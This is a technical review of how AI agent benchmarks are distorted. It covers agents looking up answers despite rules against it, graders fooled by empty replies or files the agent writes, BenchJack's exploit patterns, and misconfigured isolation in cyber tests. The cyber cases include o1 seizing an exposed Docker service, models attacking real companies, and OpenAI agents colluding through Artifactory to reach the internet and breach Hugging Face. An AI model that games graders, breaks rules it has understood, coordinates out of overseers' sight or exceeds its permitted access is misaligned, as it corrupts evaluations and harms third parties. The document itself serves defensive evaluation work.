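AISI's tasks had clear rules, and its cheating rates are closer to Dreadnode's with a rule than without one. The tasks and definitions differ, each Dreadnode figure rests on only 23 runs, and AISI calls its figures lower bounds. Even so, the same model can appear to cheat often or only occasionally depending on how the tester sets up the test. Finding out how much each factor contributes would require applying one definition to all three sets of Cybench transcripts.

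### From a 41.5% pass rate to a 26.1% solve rate

Without a rule, Dreadnode's agents passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5%). Removing the 78 passes that involved cheating leaves 132, a solve rate of 26.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15.4-point gap to cheating and say cheating inflated individual scores up to fivefold.

Their other results point to a smaller effect. When they forbade cheating, the solve rate rose to 36.0% with the standard rule and 34.4% with the severe one, so many agents that had looked up an answer could have found it themselves. If about 35% better estimates the agents' ability, cheating inflated the average score by 6 or 7 points. The 26.1% figure understates their ability because it counts every run with a forbidden search as a failure.

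Two of the three models with the most cheated passes show this clearly. Without a rule, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of 23 tasks, but only 8 of them cleanly, so by the researchers' measure its score was 2.4 times too high. With the standard rule, it passed 20 tasks without cheating at all. GPT-5.4, whose score was five times too high without a rule, went from 2 clean passes out of 10 to 9 out of 11 with the standard rule. The researchers estimate that chance can change a model's result by about four tasks, and both gains exceed that. The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, rose only from 11 clean passes to 14, which could be chance.

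On the hardest tasks, by contrast, almost the entire score came from cheating. Without a rule, agents passed failproof, robust-cbc and partial-tenacity in 20 of 66 runs, and all 20 passes involved cheating. In the 129 runs with a rule, there was one clean pass. An apparent success rate of 30% on these tasks thus corresponds to a real rate of about 1%, which is consistent with the error model.

One transcript, from another task called locktalk, shows how such a pass can happen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a server's access rules. It then searched for the challenge by name and found a write-up that gave the one step it had been unable to find, a doubled slash in the web address. It adapted the method and captured the flag.

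### Package mirrors and lists of allowed sites

The most reliable remedy is to install everything the agent needs beforehand, then disconnect the container from the network. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the agent's container can reach only the service that runs the model.

Preparing or grading a task may still require a connection. Poolside had difficulty blocking GitHub because its set-up and grading software downloaded packages from there. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes the same conflict in training environments. In one collection, 11 of 19 perfect rewards came from network fetches, but the set-up needed the network to copy repositories and install dependencies. The tester can often resolve this by opening the network for set-up, closing it while the agent works, and grading in a separate container. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* restricts the network only while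 the agent works, then regrades each patch in a clean container.

If the agent must install packages, the tester can provide a mirror, which is a local copy of a package registry. An ordinary mirror still contains the release that fixes the bug, so the tester's mirror should offer only versions from before the fix or leave out the project under repair. Cyber tasks seldom need this precaution, since a public package is unlikely to contain a competition flag.

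For tasks that need websites, the tester can block known sources of answers (a blocklist) or allow only approved sites (an allowlist). SWE-Bench Pro Verified uses a blocklist. Poolside found blocking GitHub effective for the SWE-bench family, but agents kept looking elsewhere, and a blocklist works only if it names every site with a copy of the answers. An allowlist can exclude a useful site that nobody thought of. CAISI chose an allowlist for cyber tests after reading transcripts to see which sites agents used legitimately, such as FactorDB, a database of factorised numbers that helps with cryptography challenges.

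A site the agent is allowed to reach can still host the answer. GitHub, for example, has both the source code of useful packages and the fix the agent is asked to write, so an agent with access to the whole domain can look up the fix.

Testers often enforce these lists with a proxy, a program that passes on approved requests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) warns that "proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment". The proxy setting tells programs where to send requests, but an agent can ignore it and connect directly unless the network blocks every other route. Even on a closed network, an agent may find copies of the answer already on the machine. *AuraForge* (2026) describes agents that recovered the original package from the Python files of their own scaffold.

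A tester can check the restriction by repeating the commands that retrieved the answer in earlier runs and then running new agents. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) shows why both steps are necessary. After one repair, the old commands failed, but one of seven new attempts reached the protected content through another copy. On a different task, three attempts had passed by retrieving a description from the original project's site. After the maintainers blocked external access, neither the old commands nor new attempts retrieved it.

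Blocking network access makes a test less like real work, where looking things up is part of the job. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a program for rendering images and found a similar one on the website of the person who wrote it. They did not want to call this cheating, because relating a problem to one already solved is an important engineering skill. A tester who wants to measure that skill has to leave the network open and find another way to keep the answer from the agent.

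### Unpublished tasks

An agent can have full internet access without finding the answer if nobody has published it. Jain makes this argument for CursorBench, whose tasks come from private code. For security competitions, Kouremetis and colleagues cite a proposal to use live challenges that have no public write-ups yet.

Some benchmarks keep adding new bug reports from public projects so that models cannot have seen the fixes in training. But developers have usually merged the fix by the time a report becomes a task, so an agent with internet access can find it as easily as an old one. Private code needs protection too. Superconductor took its tasks from its own product, and agents still retrieved solutions from GitHub until the company blocked access.

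However, outsiders cannot inspect private tasks for the faults that auditors found in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Readers of a CursorBench score have to trust a company that also sells one of the models it tests. Private tasks also do not stay private forever. Han and colleagues warn that published search logs can spread test questions beyond their original source.

### Instructions not to look up the answer

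The easiest remedy is to tell agents not to look up the answer, and Dreadnode measured the effect of doing so. Under its standard rule, it told agents to exploit the actual weakness and not to search the internet for the flag or solution. Under its severe rule, it listed forbidden actions and warned agents that taking any of them would mean automatic failure.

| | No rule | Standard rule | Severe rule |
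|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Cheated passes | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs that cheated through the web | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs that looked for answers in the test's own files or settings | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The severe rule cut web cheating by 84%, but searches of the test's own files and settings did not fall. Seven models made such searches under the severe rule but not when there was no rule. Eight models still got at least one pass by cheating.

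The full version of *Every Model Cheats* doesn't support the claim in its shorter blog version (Kouremetis, 2026) that the rules increased cheating in four models. The paper attributes most of the increases, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's rise from one cheated pass to two, to ordinary variation. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which attempted to cheat on 7 tasks without a rule and 16 with the standard one. That increase is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the model did not cheat under the severe rule.

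Agents sometimes break a rule they have understood. Under the severe rule, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up for a cryptography task and noted that it should not read it. About 80 messages later, after more failed attempts, it opened a write-up and used the method to get the flag. *AuraForge* also reports that agents retrieved reference code although the prompt prohibited it.

A rule against looking up answers can also forbid too much. CAISI's CVE-Bench prompt used to ban looking up any additional information about a weakness, which would rule out downloading the affected program's source code, a normal step for a human researcher. The new version lets agents download and inspect the code, but not look up exploits or detailed analyses. After CAISI clarified its prompts, its transcript reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

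## Graders that accept work that was not done

An agent that cannot find the answer can still pass if the grader checks too little. A grader may accept an empty reply, miss a wrong result, or take its verdict from a file that the agent could have written. Testers can find the simplest of these faults without running a model.

### Do-nothing and random agents

A do-nothing agent ends every run immediately or returns an empty reply. It makes no model calls, so testers can run it on every task at almost no cost, and the grader should reject it every time. In the error model, an agent with no ability scores g, so any score above zero for the do-nothing agent directly measures false passes that require no action.

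Zhu and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on tau-bench's simulated customer-service tasks. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where a GPT-4o agent had scored 35%.

The agent passed because some customers ask for things that company policy forbids. Zhu's *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives the example of a customer who wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, sees the restriction and refuses. The grader compares the final database with the one the correct actions would produce, and on some tasks it also looks for required text in the agent's messages. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and these tasks require no text, so the grader cannot tell an agent that checked the ticket from one that did nothing. This was true of 19 of the 50 airline tasks.

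The 38% overestimate that Zhu and colleagues report applies only to an agent that does nothing. An agent that looks up the booking and then refuses deserves to pass. Real agents also fail some of these tasks, presumably by making changes they should have refused. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports airline scores for 14 models, and at least seven were below 38%. GPT-5 scored 30%, or 15 tasks, so it must have failed at least four of the 19 tasks that an idle agent passes. DeepSeek R1 scored 10% and must have failed at least 14 of them.

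The do-nothing agent has an even larger advantage on tau-bench's measure of reliability, the share of tasks an agent passes in all k attempts. Real agents tend to score lower as k grows because they sometimes fail a task they passed on another attempt, while the do-nothing agent scores 38% for any k.

Later repairs have not clearly removed the problem. The leaderboard's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* omits those tasks. The listed faults are mostly wrong answer keys and unclear task texts, so the remaining 26 tasks could include anywhere from none to all of the 19 that reward inaction. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that the March 2026 release of the successor, tau2-bench, still graded airline tasks by the database and required text. For retail tasks, that release added a check in which a language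 model judges statements about the conversation, but only 40 of the 112 tasks contain any such statements.

Testing a grader with a random agent can reveal faults that testing with a do-nothing agent misses. On two CVE-Bench tasks, the grader used to count a failed login as a success, so a do-nothing agent would fail but one that typed random passwords would pass. On tau-bench, some tasks require only that the reply contain a short text such as "4". An agent that printed the whole database passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

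Guessing fails on some benchmarks. CAISI found that every model it examined on Cybench had tried to guess a flag at least once, but none had succeeded. Flags are long, so a guess is very unlikely to match one.

Testers should also submit malformed work. In MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, if the scoring code raises an error, the grader catches it and records an empty score, which later steps do not treat as a failure.

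### Tests that miss a wrong result

Agents that do nothing fail on SWE-bench because some of the tests fail until the code is changed. A wrong change can still pass if there are too few tests. In one task, the agent has to make a function in seaborn, a Python charting library, handle missing values. The function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The test deletes both values from the same five rows, so it never covers a row where only one is missing.

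The agent IBM SWE-1.0 passed with a patch that removes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. A single missing x value therefore stops the program. If an x is missing in one row and a y in another, the lists have equal lengths but the values are paired wrongly, and the function fits a curve to them without warning. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found such undeserved passes on about 5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

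Adding more tests doesn't help if they all have the same gap. KernelBench tests each program on random numbers but never changes the size of the input or its layout in memory. Some of its tasks also have outputs that barely depend on the input values. One computes the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. The mean is always 1/n, so a program that ignores its input can pass.

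To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues asked the model o3-mini to look for flaws in a sample of generated programs and write a test for each one. They checked these tests by hand, then ran them on a large set of programs that an earlier project had published. The original grader had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

### Effects with another cause

CVE-Bench's grader checks for the effect of an attack on a web application, such as a new file or a server that no longer responds. But an agent can often produce the same effect without exploiting the weakness the task is about.

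In one of CAISI's runs, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would send the server into an infinite loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success. CAISI found similar passes by GPT-4o, o1, o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, and several models had found the same loopholes. Such a pass shows that the agent can overload a small test server, but not that it can exploit the intended weakness.

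*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two similar faults that CVE-Bench's developers found. One type of task requires the agent to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether the server had received a request. The developers became suspicious when an agent using GPT-4o, a relatively weak model, kept succeeding at a complex task of this type. The agent had been contacting the server itself. After the developers made the server reject traffic from anywhere except the application, success rates fell by up to 10%.

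In another type of task, the agent extracts data by inserting a command that delays the database, then timing the response. The grader searched the database log for the delay command, so an agent could pass by placing it in a part of the query that the database never executes. The new version requires the agent to produce data from a particular column. This change affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points.

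Both repairs require evidence that only the intended attack should produce. Such evidence is harder to find for a crash, but a tester could replay the agent's requests against a copy of the server with the weakness fixed. If that copy also crashes, the attack did not depend on the weakness.

### Results that the agent can write

SWE-bench's harness reads the results from the text that the test program prints in the container. It restores the original test files before the tests start, which protects against agents that edit them. CAISI saw five models edit the tests, and the edits never changed a grade.

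However, the harness does not remove new files that the agent's patch adds, and the test program automatically loads certain settings files. Code in such a file runs inside the test program and can change the printed results that the grader relies on. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that a nine-line file is enough to pass almost every task. (This is a different group from the developers of the auditor ABA.)

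A related fault occurs when the agent and the grader share a machine, even if the agent's code never runs during grading. SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. The password stopped the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by substituting a trivial test.

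### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built a tool called BenchJack to look for such faults before anyone tests an agent. It directs a coding agent, in their experiments Claude Code, through three stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the agent reads the benchmark's code, lists every task and maps where an agent's output reaches the grader.
2. Flaw scan: it searches for eight known flaw patterns with the help of conventional code-analysis tools. It records the location and severity of each flaw and the tasks affected.
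3. Exploit construction: it writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any task.

The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. It can't alter the grader beforehand. In this last stage, testers check a suspected flaw by seeing whether the exploit gets a high score.

Wang and colleagues derived the eight patterns from earlier incidents. They also wrote a 30-question checklist for benchmark builders, and one item on it is to run a do-nothing agent on every task.

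| Flaw pattern | What goes wrong | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and grader share a container or a running program | Grade outside the agent's container |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can read the reference answers | Keep answers off the agent's machine |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs the agent's answer as code | Treat the answer only as data |
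| Instructions to a model judge | The answer tells the language model that grades it to approve | Mark off the answer and cross-check with fixed rules |
| Weak text matching | A long list of guesses contains the right answer | Require a near-exact match for short answers |
| Gaps in grading logic | The grader skips a check or ignores its own crash | Run a do-nothing agent on every task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader accepts a result the agent could have written | Compute the result where the agent cannot change it |
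| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights that the task does not need | Grant only what the task requires |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and WebArena. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is, because dozens of single-task flaws may barely change the score, while one shared flaw can expose every task. The exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks and passed fewer than 90% of the tasks on the tenth, AgentBench.

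Earlier reviews missed some of these faults. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues assessed SWE-bench Verified with their own checklist, found no vulnerabilities and described its evaluation process as secure. Terminal-Bench's adversarial checks also missed some faults.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones in the patched versions. Only four of the ten patches cut the share of tasks that an exploit could pass by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. The researchers attribute this to the design of those benchmarks, because patching the code doesn't help much when the agent and grader still share an environment.

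They continued with AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld (a test of desktop computer use) and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of patching the benchmarks and attacking them again, the share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

The researchers chose these four after seeing that the first patches had held up comparatively well, so the four are not a representative sample. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the same team's earlier audit scored 73% on OSWorld. A month later the exploit rate on OSWorld was above 90%, so a failed attack is limited evidence that a grader is safe.

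### What an exposure proves

An exploit that passes every task shows that false passes are possible, but not that any published score contains one. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call a score misleading only if a shortcut was available, the agent used it, and the grader credited the result. BenchJack shows that shortcuts exist and earn credit, but it does not examine whether the agents on the leaderboards used them.

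In the error model, BenchJack's figure is the value g would have if an agent used the exploit every time it could not do a task. A real agent's g also depends on how often it finds the exploit and chooses to use it. BenchJack has the benchmark's source code and an explicit goal of cheating, whereas an agent under test usually has neither. (It may have seen the code of a public benchmark in training.)

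Wang and colleagues reply that capable models find such routes without being asked, so developers should secure a benchmark before using it. They cite METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, which found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited graders in more than 30% of runs. The models inspected the grader's running code or replaced parts of it, which is possible only when the agent can access the grader. They also cite Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model wrote an exploit that deleted itself after running.

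METR's figure is strong evidence that models exploit graders unprompted, but it is not a general rate. Buntz notes that on some tasks where models could see the scoring code, they exploited the grader in every run. Another of Wang and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, does not support their case. They say it found tests that accept wrong solutions, but most of the faults it found were tests that reject correct ones.

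CAISI's old transcripts, including the ones showing crashed servers on CVE-Bench, are useful because they come from ordinary test runs in which nobody had asked the models to look for flaws. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI looked for code that passed the tests but clearly would not work as a real fix. It found such code on five of 498 tasks for o4-mini and on none for the four other models. In one case, a check in the program was failing because some data overlapped, and o4-mini disabled the check instead of removing the duplicates.

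In the case closest to BenchJack's exploit, o3 tried to make the tests in SWE-bench Verified load a newer, already repaired version of the software. In some runs it tried this by adding a file that changes how Python starts. The attempts failed. CAISI concludes that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks and that attempts were much more common.

The evidence therefore supports the researchers' reply, but not the idea that scores are as inflated as BenchJack's exploits could make them. CAISI's results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and later models may exploit flaws that those models failed to exploit.

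### Repairs and their costs

The most important fix is to separate the grader from the agent. The harness stops the agent, copies out only the work the agent was asked to produce, and grades it in a clean container with fresh copies of the tests. This would have protected SWE-Lancer, because a test file replaced by the agent would not have been copied into the clean container.

Because SWE-bench's grader has to run the agent's code alongside the tests, the harness needs both a clean container and a way to discard added files that change how the tests run. Discarding those files can break some valid fixes that need a new settings file. In a stricter design, a separate test program sends inputs to the agent's code and checks the outputs, but someone would have to rewrite the many existing tests that call functions inside the code directly.

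In Terminal-Bench, the result of a task may be a whole configured machine with running services, so the harness cannot capture it by copying a few files. The harness can test a service from outside by sending it requests. When the grader has to run on the same machine, Wang and colleagues recommend protecting the grader's files with operating system permissions and checking that the grading scripts are intact before running them.

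Graders should also check how the agent reached the result when the final state alone doesn't show whether it did the work. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) explains that tau2-bench separates tools that read data from tools that change it. A grader could use the record of tool calls to require that an agent looked up the ticket before refusing a refund, and could also check that the agent told the customer why. But a grader that requires one particular lookup will fail an agent that found the same information with another tool.

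A language model can judge a refusal more flexibly, but it also makes mistakes. In one WebArena task, the agent had to work out how long it takes to walk from one university to another and then drive to the airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53, and the model judge accepted it. The judge also accepted empty replies on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

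Adding tests to a grader that has too few can introduce requirements that the task text never mentions. *TestJack* (2026) tries to prevent this by dividing the work between several AI agents. One audits a passing solution and writes tests that expose its faults. Another writes tests for requirements that the existing tests don't check, before it has seen any solution. A reviewer agent then compares the tests from the audit with the task instructions and decides which to keep. This reduces the risk of testing for one programmer's choices, though the reviewer can misread the instructions.

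As with network restrictions, the tester should try both old and new attacks on a repaired grader. Do-nothing, random and malformed submissions should still fail. The tester should also check that the reference solution and at least one correct solution that works differently still pass, because a grader that rejects everything would also stop every attack.

An audit that checks only for false passes, or only for false failures, cannot show whether fixing one has caused the other. BenchJack looks for false passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 failed runs for correct work that graders had rejected, so it could not find false passes. A tester who has made a grader stricter also needs to read some of the new failures to check whether it is rejecting correct work.

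## Misconfigured isolation in tests of dangerous capabilities

A defect in an ordinary agent test distorts a score and rarely does other harm. Tests of hacking ability are riskier because the tester tells the agent to break into computers and often switches off the safeguards that would normally stop it. If the network is misconfigured, the agent may attack the tester's own machines or someone else's. In 2026, agents under test broke into the systems of several real organisations.

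### What isolation should guarantee

A typical cyber test puts the agent on one machine and a flag on another, and the agent has to break into the second machine to get the flag. Isolation should let the agent attack the target machines and use any supporting service the task needs, such as a package mirror. It should block access to everything else, including the host machine that runs the containers, the software that manages them, the grader, other agents' runs and the internet.

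A configuration error can make the task unsolvable by cutting the agent off from its target, or it can open a route to something the agent should not be able to access. The two errors are worse together, because an agent that cannot reach its target tends to keep looking for other ways forward and may then find the open route.

### The o1 case of 2024

Both errors occurred together in a test described in OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on the models o1-preview and o1-mini. The agent, a version of o1-preview without its final safety training, had to obtain a flag by exploiting a weakness in software on a target container. The target failed to start because of a bug in OpenAI's infrastructure. A separate misconfiguration had left the management service for Docker, the software that runs the containers, reachable from the agent's network. Anyone who can send commands to that service controls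 the containers on the machine. The agent found the service and used it to obtain the flag.

The agent got the right flag without exploiting the intended weakness, so counting the challenge as solved would have been a mistake. OpenAI had more than a hundred challenges, so one false pass could add at most about one percentage point to the score. A fault shared by all the challenges would have inflated the score far more, because OpenAI gave each model 12 attempts per challenge and counted a single success as a solution. An agent that exploited such a fault in only 10% of its attempts would pass about 72% of the challenges (1 − 0.9¹²).

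OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk as low. It also reported that its infrastructure had remained secure because it did not rely on the boundaries around containers or virtual machines. When OpenAI later tested the full o1 model, it did not see this kind of behaviour on its cyber tasks. The model may have changed, or the tests may not have contained similar bugs.

### AISI's unsolvable task

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that a misconfiguration had made impossible. The agent tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from a service on the open internet. The attempt set off a security alert but failed, and no information leaked. AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

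No legitimate pass was possible on this task, so a failure reveals nothing about an agent's hacking ability.

### Real companies attacked from Irregular's tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude attacked real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

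All six runs involved Irregular's test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What led the agent outside | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had the same name as a real website | Credentials and several hundred rows of a company's production data |
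| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Fictional documents named a package that did not exist on the real public registry | 15 real systems that ran software it had published, and further systems at one security company |
| Internal research model (one run) | The agent could not reach its fictional target | One company's web application |

The flags were on simulated machines, so a grader that checked only for the flag would normally have failed an agent that broke into a real company. Anthropic does not report the grades, but six runs out of 141,006 could hardly change an average score.

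Other developers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models attacked a real website during an Irregular test because the site had the same name as the fictional target. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into an unidentified company's systems and altered part of them, according to Samaa TV's *Meta says AI model hacked third-party service during evaluation*, which relays reporting by The Information. Irregular attributed this incident to the same fault in its environment. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* and Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) both name Google, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as developers that disclosed hacking incidents in Irregular's tests.

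Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, shifts the emphasis of the company's explanation to the matching name. The company normally checks invented names against real ones, but missed this website because it was not widely known. Irregular also warns that someone can register a domain matching an invented name after the test has been built. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that these are different causes and that Irregular does not specify which one applied. He also criticises Irregular's claim that the disclosures were not separate incidents, arguing that several incidents can share a cause.

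The open connection matters more than the name, because an agent on a closed network could not have reached the real website whatever it was called. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg event that his company had not set up the isolation guards as intended. Bloomberg reports that he blamed human error and time pressure and called the fix "very straightforward". Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours before a model's release to run thousands of simulations or more.

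### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI intended to seal off the containers in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and had tested the set-up. But the agents needed to install packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package service that it ran internally and that could download packages from the internet. Many containers also used the same login for Artifactory. The service therefore linked containers that should have been separate, and connected all of them indirectly to the internet.

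The agents left messages for one another in Artifactory, which the shared login allowed. To reach the internet, they had to exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in the service. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* rightly warns against treating this as the same failure as Irregular's, where the connection was already open. OpenAI's weakness was a design in which one compromised service could give agents access to the internet.

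In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

The benchmark was ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some of the 198 may only be very hard, but if all were impossible, no agent could legitimately score above 78%.

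The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already worked out their flags from public code, but they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have gained a false pass by submitting the one it already had.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents:

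- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, heavy use by the agents put Artifactory out of action. OpenAI blocked the known routes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day by a different route.

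OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

### AISI's July tests, where internet access was deliberate

In late July 2026, AISI gave agents internet access in cyber tests to make the tests more realistic and let the agents download tools. It had also disabled the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The most serious was an agent's attempt to get harmful code accepted into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

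These agents had not escaped, and the network was working as AISI intended. However, in some runs, a configuration error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its permitted scope. This may have encouraged agents to go out of scope, but they also did so in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. According to OpenAI, it did not explain how they could use the internet. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, considered the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and disabled filters.

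Irregular needed to configure its network as it and its customers had intended. AISI's network already worked as intended, so AISI had to reconsider what access to allow. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer network controls into these tests.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three more incidents in October. Agents in an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff, but did not access private data.

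### Whether an unplanned route shows capability

Evaluators can treat one of these runs as void if the agent never used the skill under test because, as AISI warns, a model can appear to have a capability when it has exploited the task or its environment. Alternatively, they can count the unplanned route as evidence, since a hacking test is meant to test whether a model can break into computers. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls.

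Which reading is right depends on what the route required and whether a real target would offer it. OpenAI notes that most of the solutions o1-preview and o1-mini found to its hacking challenges were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. One challenge was meant to require an advanced Python technique, but a simple one was enough. The weakness was in the target, so a real system with the same flaw would be just as vulnerable. The pass should get full credit, although it does not show that the model knows the advanced technique.

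At the other extreme, agents found the flag in a Cybench configuration file. Reading it took almost no skill, and a real target would not come with the test's answer file. A pass obtained this way does not count under either interpretation.

The o1 case lies between these. Real companies sometimes expose management services by mistake, and using one takes some knowledge of networks and system administration. But this service belonged to the tester's host and gave the agent control over the container that held the flag. The run is not a valid test of the intended weakness, but it is modest evidence that the model could find and use an exposed service. OpenAI described the behaviour as ordinary troubleshooting, but also as an example of a model acquiring extra resources when its goal proved impossible.

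The targets in the Irregular cases were real, so realism is not in doubt, but they were easy to break into. Anthropic reports that the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Irregular concludes that the incident with the matching name reveals nothing notable about the models' capabilities, because the website lacked several common protections. Both companies have an interest in playing the incidents down, but the techniques they describe support Irregular's conclusion. Like earlier tests, the runs show that the models can attack poorly protected systems.

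The Hugging Face attack is much stronger evidence because the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them to enter a production system, which is close to what ExploitGym tries to measure. An assessment of the models' danger would be badly misleading if it left out the attack because the agents had abandoned their tasks. But the attack does not show what one agent could do alone. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones its members probably could not have reached separately, even with much longer runs.

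A tester can exclude a run from the score and still use it in a risk assessment. A score estimates how often an agent completes a fixed set of tasks, so every agent has to attempt the same tasks. A risk assessment may only need to show that a model can do something at all, and one well-documented success can be enough.

### Checks before a run

The tester first confirms that every target is running. A script inside the agent's container should connect to each target, and the reference solution should retrieve the flag by the intended route. The connection check should run again at the start of every attempt, because a target may fail to start even if it worked before. If the check fails, the harness should cancel the attempt before the agent begins. AISI is adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

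Next, the tester uses the agent's account to try to get out of the environment through direct connections to outside addresses, name lookups, and requests through any proxy or package mirror. Any attempt to reach something outside the permitted list should fail. The tester should repeat the test from each target, because an agent that takes over a target can use that machine's connections.

The tester also scans for every address and service the agent can reach and compares the results with a written list of what should be reachable. This scan could have revealed the exposed Docker service in the o1 case. It would not have been enough at OpenAI in 2026, because Artifactory belonged on the list. For each permitted service, the tester should also check what it can connect to, whether other runs share it, and what its login allows. A package mirror that holds its own copies of the packages needs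 no internet connection during the test. OpenAI now aims to prevent a single compromised service from giving agents access to the internet.

Trial runs are a poor substitute for these checks. Irregular puts the rate of incidents below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and says they usually came after hundreds of turns. At that rate, 100 trial runs would have less than a 1% chance of revealing the problem, whereas one successful connection to an outside address would reveal it immediately. The checks can't rule out an unknown vulnerability in a permitted service, so the tester also needs alerts.

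Alerts are hard to design for hacking tests because the agent is supposed to behave like an attacker. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate activity. In a sealed test, the destination is a better signal than the behaviour, since any traffic to an address outside the allowed list is a fault. The tester can trigger the alert with a harmless connection to check that it reaches someone. That person also needs the authority to stop the run, which was the missing step at OpenAI on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rules for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

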